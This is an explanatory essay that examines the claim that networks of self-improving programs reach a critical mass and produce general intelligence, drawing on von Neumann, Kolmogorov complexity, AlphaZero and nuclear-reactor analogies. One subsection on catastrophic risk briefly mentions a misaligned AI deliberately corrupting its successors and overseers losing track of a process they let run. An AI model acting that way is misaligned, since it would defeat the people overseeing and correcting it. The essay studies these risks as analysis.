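# Recursive self-improvement and the idea of a critical mass of complexity

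## The claim and its five premises

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system, or a research effort that uses one, improves its own ability to make further improvements. The idea is nearly as old as AI research, but it was only theoretical until a few years ago. In one version, people build a collection of narrow programs that improve one another, and the collection can reach a critical mass of complexity. While it is simple, the improvements die away and people have to supply the next ones. Above some level of complexity, according to the claim, each round of improvement leads to another at least as large, the programs need no more outside help, and general intelligence eventually emerges. The term "critical mass" comes from nuclear physics, and Alan Turing had already compared minds to an atomic pile in 1950.

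In this claim, a module is a program with one limited function, such as compressing files or spotting faulty code. It is self-optimising if it can change itself or another module to score better on some measure. To optimise is to search through alternatives for one with a better score, though the measure may not match what anybody wanted. In a feedback loop, the output comes back as input. For example, module A improves module B, and the better B then makes A better at its next attempt. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, so a chess program lacks it even if it plays very well.

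A recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better", according to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015). He excludes programs that only rewrite their code, as some viruses do to escape detection, and programs that improve their performance while their basic method stays the same. By his definition, engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not.

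People disagree about how much of the work a machine must do for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense, and whose members soon realised they had to define the term more clearly. Does it count if people still perform some of the steps, or if they only supply hardware or approve proposals? The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for all of these cases, whether humans do almost everything or nothing, and whether the gains fizzle or explode. His definition is more useful for testing the claim because the term then carries no assumption about how strong the feedback is.

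The term "recursive self-improvement" covers claims of very different strength. The modest claim is that AI speeds up AI research, which would be true of a laboratory where engineers typed half as much code by hand and nothing else changed. A stronger claim is that the process sustains itself, so that progress keeps accelerating even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The strongest claim is that AI's own work on AI drives an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast, escalating growth in AI capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that phrase to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. Some mathematical models go further and reach infinity at a finite date, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this.

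### Good's machine and Minsky's programs

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

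Most of this is true by definition. If the machine exists, it is better than every human designer, but that doesn't guarantee that the improvement continues. The step has to repeat, with a first AI building a second and the second a third, as Ord spells out, and each machine has to be enough better at design to make the next step worth having. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design successors. The conclusion follows by induction if that thesis holds, but "unquestionably" is too strong without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, accordingly treats the matter as an open problem about growth rates, which is how much a mind gains by using its cognitive work to improve itself.

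Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar forecast in September 1966 from a lower starting point. In the passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement. Programs at the time could deal only with programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin. In the next lines, which Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky described a threshold and wrote that "once it is crossed the world will not be the same".

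Minsky's program has to understand itself well enough to work on itself, but it does not have to surpass anybody at the outset. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots. By analogy with John von Neumann's threshold for self-reproducing machines, they hypothesize that self-improvement can sustain itself only in a system that can form and use a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. They concede that nobody has a single number for the complexity of a large language model.

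Good's explosion begins after people have built a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. He expected them to get there by learning more about the brain or about human thought, not through self-improvement. The critical-mass version begins with modules that have no general ability and relies on the self-improvement loop to produce it. Both versions require that improvements lead to further improvements and that the returns hold up. The critical-mass version also needs several things that Good's definition of his machine already includes. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity has general intelligence and can tell a good design from a bad one, while a loop of file compressors would have to develop both abilities.

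Current forecasts fall somewhere in between. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. These systems already have broad abilities before the loop begins, and human researchers work alongside them. If such a loop took off, it would support the claim that improvement can sustain itself, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether narrow modules could have started one.

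### The five premises

The critical-mass claim is true only if all of the following are.

1. There is a threshold above which improvement sustains itself.
2. The modules form a closed loop that reaches the parts doing the improving and can tell gains from errors.
3. Something, whether the loop itself or the people around it, can bring the loop up to the threshold.
4. Beyond the threshold, returns and resources hold up.
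5. What grows is general intelligence, and not just skill at the loop's own tasks.

### Three modules improving one another

Suppose a programmer writes three modules. A code optimiser uses a set of rules to rewrite programs so that they run faster. A search program looks for better rules. A test writer produces tests that every rewritten program must pass, which rule out fast programs that give wrong answers. The programmer then runs the optimiser on the other two modules. The search program, now faster, tries more candidate rules each night and finds better ones, which the optimiser uses to rewrite both modules again.

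Suppose the first round makes the search program 20 percent faster, the better rules then yield another 10 percent, the next round 5, and so on. The reproduction ratio is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes after one trip round the loop. Here the ratio is one half, so the search program never gets more than about 46 percent faster, however long the loop runs. With a ratio of 1.1, the gains would be 20, 22, 24.2 percent and so on, and after ten rounds the program would be more than fifteen times as fast. Premise 1 is that a threshold at a ratio of one separates these two kinds of behaviour. A loop below the threshold is called subcritical and a loop above it supercritical. Yampolskiy's example of an optimising compiler applied to its own source code is firmly subcritical. The compiler might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing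 after a few more.

A loop can be fast without being supercritical. If the programmer moves everything to a bigger computer, the first night produces more rules, but the ratio of each further gain to the gain that produced it need not change. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same result from a simple mathematical model of AI research as a whole. More computing power or staff can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a loop can be self-amplifying for a while before progress visibly accelerates.

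Burtsev also finds that the threshold depends on the structure of the feedback and need not lie at any particular level of capability. The phrase "critical mass of complexity" fits this finding poorly. Adding a fourth and a fifth module would make the example loop more complex, but it might raise the ratio, leave it unchanged, or lower it by making errors harder to find. Anyone who holds that *complexity* is what must reach a critical level has to argue separately that the ratio rises with complexity.

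Premise 2, the closed loop that can tell gains from errors, can fail in two ways here. If the programmer never lets the search program alter the optimiser's rules, the optimiser speeds up the search program and the test writer once, and then the improvement stops. Yampolskiy describes this as non-recursive optimisation, in which one component optimises and another benefits. The loop also fails if an error is counted as a gain. For example, the optimiser might speed up the search program by deleting a slow check that no test covers. Every test passes and the score goes up, but the search program is now worse. It then supplies worse rules to the optimiser, which also rewrites the test writer.

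The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likens a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes turn into noise. The best reply is that a loop may have an outside check. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents doing AI research can try a change quickly and observe whether it speeds up their progress. In the example, a clock provides an outside check on speed, but only the tests check correctness, and they are inside the loop. Losses of this kind need not be total, and Burtsev measures them by the fraction of a potential gain that survives evaluation and is built into the next system. The reproduction ratio is proportional to that fraction. The fraction can be high with people still in the loop, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently, and low in a fully automatic loop whose output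 keeps failing its tests.

The example loop started at a ratio of one half, and premise 3 requires that something lift it past one. The loop's own gains fade too soon to make this look easy. Yampolskiy cites critics who see a "Catch 22" because a system would need greater-than-human ability just to start the process. But the programmer can add modules, replace the search method and keep working until the ratio passes one, since the claim rules out outside help only above the threshold. Seed AI, an initial system built to understand and improve its own design, is a proposal along these lines. It remains doubtful whether reaching the threshold this way takes any less human work than building general intelligence directly.

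Premise 4 (returns and resources) applies once the threshold is passed. A program contains a limited amount of waste. Once the optimiser has removed the obvious part, each further percent takes more searching, and a ratio of 1.1 can fall back below one. Burtsev's model allows for such episodes. Chan and colleagues list four frictions in real AI research: diminishing returns, the need for computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They think the feedback could overcome these frictions, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Premise 4 requires only that the loop's ratio stay above one until the loop has produced something worth calling general intelligence.

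Suppose it does stay above one, and the three modules end up a million times as fast. The programmer now has a very fast code optimiser, but it cannot read a contract or plan a drug trial, because no score in the loop ever depended on those tasks. The claim therefore needs premise 5, that the thing which grows is general intelligence. Salvaggio makes a similar objection about current systems. He argues that much of their progress in code and mathematics comes from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that this does not imply progress in whatever else they would need to improve themselves.

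The formal models have the same gap. Ord points out that recent ones often track how efficiently AI uses computing power, so they model an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He adds that such a model is still something of a lower bound, because the AI could also use its labour to raise its intelligence. That is a fair answer for AI that already does research as well as a person, as those models assume, but applying it to three modules that handle only code assumes premise 5.

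### Why the claim matters for catastrophic risk

The worry is partly about speed and partly about losing the chance to correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues observe that better chips wait years for factories, while improved software can be used in further research almost at once. Ord argues that if capability then jumps a long way between one release and the next, society cannot learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before it faces very powerful ones, and a single misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) might deliberately corrupt all its successors. Safeguards may not speed up as much. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could hasten the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. They allow that AI could also speed up safety research,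 and that defence might keep pace with attack in digital domains. Human oversight helps only if people can follow the process. Conitzer fears that they would lose track and let it run because the AI argued that it was safe, much as a judge in a bail hearing may defer to a computer's "high-risk" label. Most of these concerns would remain even if the loop were not strictly supercritical, because a loop just under the threshold, with a laboratory supplying each new push, could still advance faster than people can check it.

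## Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Premise 1 is that improvement sustains itself above some threshold. In the oldest version of this idea, the threshold is a level of machine complexity. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this version from about 1948 to 1953. He asked whether a machine can build another machine at least as complicated as itself, not whether a machine can improve itself.

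### Why machines seem bound to build simpler ones

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from September 1948, von Neumann points out that organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. This contradicts a simple argument that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. According to the argument, if machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment that reads the description and does the building. A therefore has everything in B and something extra, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

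Factories seem to obey the rule that a machine makes only things simpler than itself, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, von Neumann (1966) describes two states of mind in which opposite things seem obvious, and says a person can get into either in a minute.

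To settle the matter, Von Neumann imagined machines whose workings he could know completely. They float in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part: girders, muscles that contract when stimulated, organs that weld or cut, and a few logical switches. The choice of parts matters a great deal, because a list that included a whole organism as a single part would leave nothing to explain, while a list of only atoms would turn the problem into one of physics. Von Neumann thought that only common sense could pick a list between these extremes.

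### One description with two uses

His answer needs three devices and a stored description.

The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts. It can build machines bigger than itself, because a bigger machine only needs a longer description. This doesn't yet defeat the argument, since the description is as complex as the machine it describes and somebody had to supply it. The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, runs A to build the described machine and B to copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases the pair.

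The three devices together form a machine, D. If D contains a description of D, it builds a second D, copies the description and inserts the copy into the new machine. The offspring is identical to the parent, although none of the three devices could have reproduced itself alone.

The description covers only D, which is fully specified before anybody writes the description, so the machine avoids an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. The copier treats the description as a row of marks, without needing to interpret it. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* distinguish two uses of the description, translation and copying. Cells use DNA in both ways, and von Neumann compared his description to a gene five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

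Von Neumann also considered a machine that inspects itself and copies what it finds. Probing a working machine sets off its parts, so the machine changes during the inspection. He suspected that this method would also run into logical paradoxes. A stored description, by contrast, stays unchanged while the copier reads it. Storing a description also helps with Yampolskiy's concern that a system that models itself fills its whole memory with the model, then has to model any extra memory too, and never finishes. This is a real obstacle for a machine that has to predict its own output. A machine that only stores, copies and edits its own design avoids it, although editing a design well requires an understanding that copying does not.

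Complexity can grow when the description also covers a further device, F, which the machine builds as a by-product each time it reproduces. If a random accident alters the part of the description covering A, B or C, the offspring will probably be sterile. If it alters the part covering F, the offspring will make a slightly different device, and so will its own offspring, because the copier duplicates the altered description as faithfully as the original. Damage to the parent's F alone would not be inherited. If a change to the description makes F more elaborate, the offspring is more complicated than its parent, which was impossible according to the original argument.

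### What the construction establishes

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a "critical size" can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above it construction "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He measured complexity crudely, by the number of parts, and guessed that the threshold was in the millions, though he said he had no good estimate. He also admitted that nobody knew what complication was or how to measure it, and he would have preferred a measure based on what a machine can do.

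The construction proves that complexity can grow, but it doesn't show how fast. The growth has no direction, since the changes are random and most are lethal, and none of A, B and C can test whether the new F is better than the old one. Von Neumann listed evolution toward more complicated and more efficient machines as the last of his five main questions, and he expected to answer it only in part because he had no clear definition of efficiency. The condition "if properly arranged" also matters, because a machine with ten million parts and no way to copy its description could still build only machines simpler than itself.

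Readers have disagreed about what von Neumann's design achieved. Barry McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), argues that von Neumann's real problem was how complexity can grow, and that reproduction was only part of the answer. On this reading, the construction gives a family of machines, from fairly simple to arbitrarily complex, that share the same constructor, copier and controller. Small changes to the description lead from one machine to another, so a lineage could become more complex while reproducing at every step, though it won't necessarily do so. The design looks far too elaborate if the goal was only self-reproduction. Growing crystals reproduce in a loose sense, and in 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton made a pattern of fewer than a hundred cells that copies itself on a grid, but his pattern offers no comparable route to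 greater complexity. McMullin's reading fits the texts well, since von Neumann excluded crystals by requiring that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations. The book chapter *From Idea to Reality* also notes that some reviews give too little emphasis to von Neumann's interest in evolution.

Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a report on robots that could build more robots on other worlds, write that nobody had published a value for the threshold in sixty years. They define the threshold using a theory that replaces complexity with rank, which Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) develop further in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*. A machine has rank zero if nothing it makes is a machine, rank one if it can make a rank-zero machine but nothing higher, and so on. The descendants of such a machine lose at least one rank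 per generation until the line dies out. Other machines can start a line of descent that never has to end, and the threshold is the rank that separates them from the rest. In a finite collection of machines, an endless line must return to a machine it has already produced, so such a line is possible exactly when the collection contains a closed cycle.

This makes the threshold exact, but it's a threshold for sustaining a lineage, not for improving it. A bacterium that copies itself unchanged forever is above it. In terms of the reproduction ratio, a lineage of machines can maintain its numbers and complexity indefinitely while each improvement causes hardly any further improvement.

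In software, the threshold is far below a million parts because the parts are so powerful. The text of a program is a description that a computer can both execute and copy, and the operating system supplies the machinery for doing so. Self-copying programs can be a few lines long, and computer viruses have spread altered copies of themselves for decades. The three modules from the example in the previous section would start out above the threshold. If the critical-mass claim is about this threshold, programs crossed it long ago without becoming generally intelligent.

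### Computational universality

Von Neumann modelled his constructor on a discovery by Alan Turing that involves an undisputed threshold. Turing described simple machines that have a finite number of internal states and read and write marks on a paper tape, one square at a time. He proved that one such machine can imitate every other, including much more complex ones, if its tape holds a description of the machine to imitate. Such a machine is computationally universal, meaning that with enough time and tape it can compute anything that any other computer can. Extra parts can make it faster, but they don't expand the set of functions it can compute.

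Very small systems can be universal. Rule 110 is a rule for a row of cells, each either black or white. At every step, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. In all other cases it becomes white. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is universal, provided the row starts with a suitable pattern that repeats forever on both sides. So a system can cross a sharp threshold in what it can compute without any runaway growth in its abilities. The row computes whatever the starting pattern encodes, and somebody still has to find a useful pattern.

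A defender of critical mass could say that there is a second, higher threshold at which a program becomes able to improve itself without limit. Rule 110 is not evidence against this. The abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow are not much evidence for it either, since people make the models larger. Nobody knows where such a threshold would be. Yampolskiy lists both the minimum intelligence and the minimum program size among the open problems. He guesses that the minimum intelligence is around human level, though he doesn't rule out something lower. He adds that if the smallest workable program turned out to be tiny, brute-force search might find it. He also says it's possible that the necessary complexity is always more than a system of that complexity can understand, much as a squirrel can't work out how a squirrel's brain operates.

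In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney suggests that the minimum complexity might be that of the underlying hardware or programming language, plus that of some model of the environment. He leaves the size of that model unknown. Unlike von Neumann, he had an exact measure of complexity, and that measure leads to an objection to the whole idea.

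### Kolmogorov complexity and Mahoney's limit

Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* warns that the word "complexity" seems to explain all sorts of things because it brings to mind a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears. The mathematical meaning is much narrower. The Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic complexity, of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since the shortest way to produce it is to list the results.

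One objection to recursive self-improvement, listed in the mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?*, is that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Taken literally, this is false. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc in which a machine produces copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. All the descendants are different, and there are only finitely many programs shorter than any given length, so the descendants' complexity must eventually exceed any given limit, even though they gain only digits in the model number.

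The same argument works in general. Let P₁ be a program that writes an improved program P₂, which writes P₃, and so on. Suppose that the process is closed, so that no information comes in from outside, and deterministic, so that nothing depends on chance. Then there is always a short recipe for the nth program: start with P₁ and run the process until it has produced program number n. The recipe consists of P₁, the number n and a fixed set of instructions. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity,

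K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms.

The logarithm appears because writing down a number n takes about log₂ n binary digits. A billion rounds of self-improvement therefore add about 30 bits, plus a little overhead. A computer that produced a quintillion new versions every second for a billion years would add about 115 bits, roughly the size of fourteen letters of text.

As Yampolskiy describes it, Mahoney's own version adds a goal, which is a function that scores a program's output. Each program in the sequence must score higher than the one before. The complexity of the nth program still grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge in practice. That is a serious problem if intelligence consists of information stored in the program, but this premise is disputed.

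### Skill from computation alone

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows that capability and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly. It learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked further ahead along them. The network was then trained on the moves the search rated best, and its better suggestions improved the next search. After about four hours, with some 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

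The training ran for 700,000 steps. If all the random numbers come from a formula with a fixed starting value, the process is closed and deterministic, and Mahoney's limit applies. The finished player's Kolmogorov complexity can then exceed that of the untrained program by at most about twenty bits, which is enough to write down the number 700,000. The player therefore became much better at chess with almost no gain in Kolmogorov complexity.

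It did gain the results of a great deal of computation. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called logical depth, which is roughly the time a nearly shortest program needs to produce an object. A table of good chess moves is deep in this sense, although a short program can generate it. A record of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no depth, since the program only has to print the list. A hard disk full of random noise is useless, yet it has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than any AI system that fits on the same disk.

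A related argument of Yampolskiy's fails for much the same reason. He argues that if a program cannot solve some problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting is part of a method for solving the problem, so the original program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. The argument only works if "can solve" means "would solve eventually". AlphaZero before training could beat Stockfish in that sense, since it needed only several hours of training on thousands of chips, but it would have lost a game that started immediately. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* puts the reply in terms of simulation. A fixed interpreter of constant complexity can run any program, however complex, so a machine that builds a better machine could in principle have simulated it. The new machine may still run much faster, which matters a great deal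 in practice.

AlphaZero is a limited example, however. People wrote its learning method and the program never changed it, so the process was not recursive in Yampolskiy's sense. The rules of chess also let it simulate perfectly, with little computation, everything it would have to deal with. Still, AlphaZero shows that Mahoney's limit places no useful cap on skill at tasks whose rules are already in the program. Mathematics and much of programming are also tasks of this kind.

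### Information from outside

The limit does apply to facts about the world. A closed loop cannot get such facts unless its first program contains them, explicitly or in some compressed form. For example, no amount of calculation from the rules of chess will yield the melting point of tin or the street plan of Lisbon. People are not closed loops, because they take in information from outside. *Is there a model for RSI?* gives rough figures of 10 million bits of genetic information for a brain that can learn a billion bits, and nearly all of that difference has to come in through the senses.

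Real AI systems are also open. A program that reads documents, answers users or measures the result of an experiment takes in new bits, so the proof no longer applies to it. Even a source of true randomness is enough to make the proof inapplicable. Von Neumann's machines can become more complex without limit in this way, because each accidental change to the description adds information that was not in the parent. But random bits are worthless by themselves, so something has to select the useful ones.

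It's also easy to overestimate how much a program learns from checking its own work. When the code optimiser in the earlier example runs a rewritten program to see whether it gives the right answer, the result adds no information by Kolmogorov's measure, because the computer could have derived it from what it already held. The result may still be very useful, as AlphaZero's practice games were. A reading from a physical clock, however, can add information about the hardware that was nowhere in the code.

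The critical-mass claim rules out outside help once the loop has passed the threshold, but it is unclear whether that help includes information. If it does, the loop has to run in isolation. It might become extremely good at proofs, games and code, but everything it knew about the world would have to be there at the start. Yampolskiy leaves open whether recursive self-improvement is possible under those conditions. If the claim rules out only improvements that people make, Mahoney's limit is no obstacle, but the loop depends on a continuing supply of data from a world it doesn't control.

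## The chain-reaction analogy and its mathematics

A nuclear reactor also has a threshold, called its critical mass. Size matters only because it affects a ratio, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Alan Turing applied this threshold to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing restated her point by saying that a person can "inject" an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compared this to an atomic pile, as reactors were then called, that is below its critical size. A neutron that enters the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance very likely keeps growing until it destroys the pile.

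Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?", but left the question open. He admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument and described it as "recitations tending to produce belief".

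In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply, but a self-improving loop needs improvements to multiply. A machine that responded to every idea with two worse ones would be supercritical in his sense without getting better at anything. Turing's own plan for an intelligent machine didn't depend on a chain reaction. He proposed to write a simple "child" program and teach it, with an experimenter judging which versions to keep, so people would supply the improvements.

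### Chicago Pile-1

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the question about AI with the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. In the autumn of 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, with lumps of uranium in every other layer. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other uranium atoms. The pile's multiplication factor, a reproduction ratio for neutrons, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the factor below one during construction. On 2 December the team drew out the last strip in stages. The neutron count rose and levelled off at each stage until the factor passed one, and then the count kept climbing. The team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

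*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports that the factor was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. Yudkowsky gives the same factor and says that the neutron count doubled every two minutes, but Fermi reports that the intensity rose by roughly "a factor of 2 every minute" and that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. A relaxation time is usually the time in which something grows by a factor of about 2.72, which would mean that the count doubled every 1.4 minutes. The official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, uses "relaxation time" to mean the doubling time, which may be how the two-minute figure arose.

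Either way, the growth was slow, given that most neutrons cause the next fission in a tiny fraction of a second. At a factor of 1.0006, output takes about 1,155 generations to double. Those generations took a minute or more because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, as the fission fragments break down further. Without these late neutrons, the factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. According to Yudkowsky, a pile that reached 1.0006 on prompt (immediate) neutrons alone would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. Two piles with the same factor can therefore grow at speeds hundreds of times apart. The factor determines whether a chain reaction grows, but its speed also depends on the generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes.

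Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes for AI. With a ratio below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". With a ratio slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. With a prompt ratio well above one, there is an intelligence explosion, because the AI can reinvest its gains quickly by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. He says he is not arguing by analogy, and notes that a capable agent would look for a way round an obstacle, whereas the bricks in a reactor do not push a control rod back out.

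### What leakage would be in a loop of modules

A neutron near the edge of a small pile is likely to escape before it hits any uranium. As the pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and the multiplication factor rises. Leakage can greatly reduce this factor. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the team's arrangements of uranium and graphite would have had factors of 1.03 to 1.07 if infinitely large. The finished pile reached only 1.0006.

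Well before the threshold, the pile was already amplifying the stray neutrons that uranium emits by itself. If the reproduction ratio is R and R is below one, each neutron from outside the chain leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

neutrons, counting itself. The total is 2 when the ratio is one half, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A test foil near the centre of the pile gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 1,940 at layer 47 and 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi's team plotted these readings, corrected for the size of the pile, and predicted from the curve that it would become critical at about layer 56. A self-improving loop just below its threshold would amplify its programmers' contributions in the same way, and the amplification would climb steeply as the ratio neared one. This would be a useful warning if anybody could measure it as cleanly as Fermi measured his foils.

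*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the experiment was safe because Fermi understood the process in advance. He needed to, because a neutron multiplication factor about 0.65 percent higher would have made the pile explode. This is mostly right, but his theory was less exact than this account implies. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for, and daily measurements during construction made up for the error.

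Enlarging a pile cannot make it critical if its multiplication factor would be below one even at infinite size. Impurities in the uranium and graphite also capture neutrons, as ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File* explains, so a pile built from materials that were too impure would have stayed subcritical at any size. Fermi thought that obtaining pure enough materials was probably the greatest single difficulty of the project.

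In a loop of modules, a gain leaks out if no other module can use it. Suppose the search program from the earlier three-module example gets better at finding rules that speed up graphics code. If none of the three modules contains graphics code, the loop gains nothing. A fourth module that draws charts of the test results could use the improvement, and if better charts then helped the search program, the reproduction ratio would rise. This is a good argument that complexity matters, because with more modules an improvement can be useful in more places. But a module that takes up the optimiser's time and gives nothing back acts like a strip of cadmium in a pile. And as in a pile, the ratio has to be above one when nothing leaks, or no number of modules will make the loop self-sustaining.

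### Burtsev's ratio

Splitting one uranium atom makes the next no harder to split, but research usually gets harder as it advances, and Burtsev includes this in his formula for the reproduction ratio:

R = a × χ / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small gain in AI's research capability would raise the productivity of further AI research if none of the benefit were lost. The share of this benefit that reaches the next AI system is χ (chi), and the rate at which further progress gets harder is σ (sigma). For example, suppose every 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI research would raise research productivity by 0.8 percent before losses, three quarters of the benefit survives, and the next gain becomes 0.5 percent harder to find. The ratio aχ/σ is then 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.2.

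The ratio applies to a small lead over the path that progress would otherwise have followed. If a lucky idea puts a laboratory slightly ahead, its better AI speeds up later research, but the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner. When the ratio is below one, the second effect is larger and the lead fades; above one, the lead keeps growing. In the simplest version of the model, a bigger budget speeds up both effects by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio. Two AI systems of equal ability can be on opposite sides of the threshold if one laboratory uses most of its AI's ideas and the other loses most of them in review.

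Above the threshold, a lead can multiply by at most R in each cycle. If τ is the time between an improvement and its effect on further research, the lead grows at a rate of at most ln R / τ. With R = 1.2 and τ = 0.5 years, this is 0.182 / 0.5, or about 0.36 per year, so a small lead takes at least about 1.9 years to double. Growth is this fast only if research moves quickly compared with the cycle. At the initial pace and difficulty of research in Burtsev's illustrative scenario without feedback, a lead would take about 44 years to double with the same R, which is too slow for anyone to notice on a graph of AI progress that the threshold had been crossed.

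The ratio may also stay above one only temporarily. In Burtsev's scenarios, progress gets ever harder as capability approaches the limit of what a given set of methods can achieve, so the ratio must eventually fall back below one. A new method can move the limit and start another episode. He arbitrarily places general intelligence halfway to this limit and superintelligence at 80 percent. Without feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach general intelligence, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts, and 96 years to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback that never becomes supercritical reduces these times to about 21 and 74 years. In a slightly supercritical scenario, they drop to about 13 and 25 years, although the ratio is back below one well before general intelligence arrives. With very strong feedback, both arrive within about five years, less than half a year apart.

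Burtsev offers these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody has measured most of the quantities they depend on. The pattern is still awkward for the critical-mass claim, because in his model general intelligence can arrive without the process ever being supercritical, and a supercritical episode can end long before general intelligence arrives. The first result depends on where he put the marker and on human researchers continuing to work throughout, which is help the three modules would not have above the threshold. Even so, it means that the arrival of general intelligence would not, by itself, be evidence that anything had gone critical.

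### Loops that keep each other going

Improvements also spread from one organisation to another. Suppose one unit of improvement in either of two laboratories produces 0.6 units in the same laboratory after one cycle and, if they share improvements, 0.5 units in the other. Without sharing, each laboratory is subcritical. A gain of 1 leads to 0.6, then 0.36, then about 0.22, and the series adds up to 2.5. With sharing, the same gain in the first laboratory leads to 0.6 there and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 1.1, then 1.21, then about 1.33. The pair is therefore supercritical, with a ratio of 1.1.

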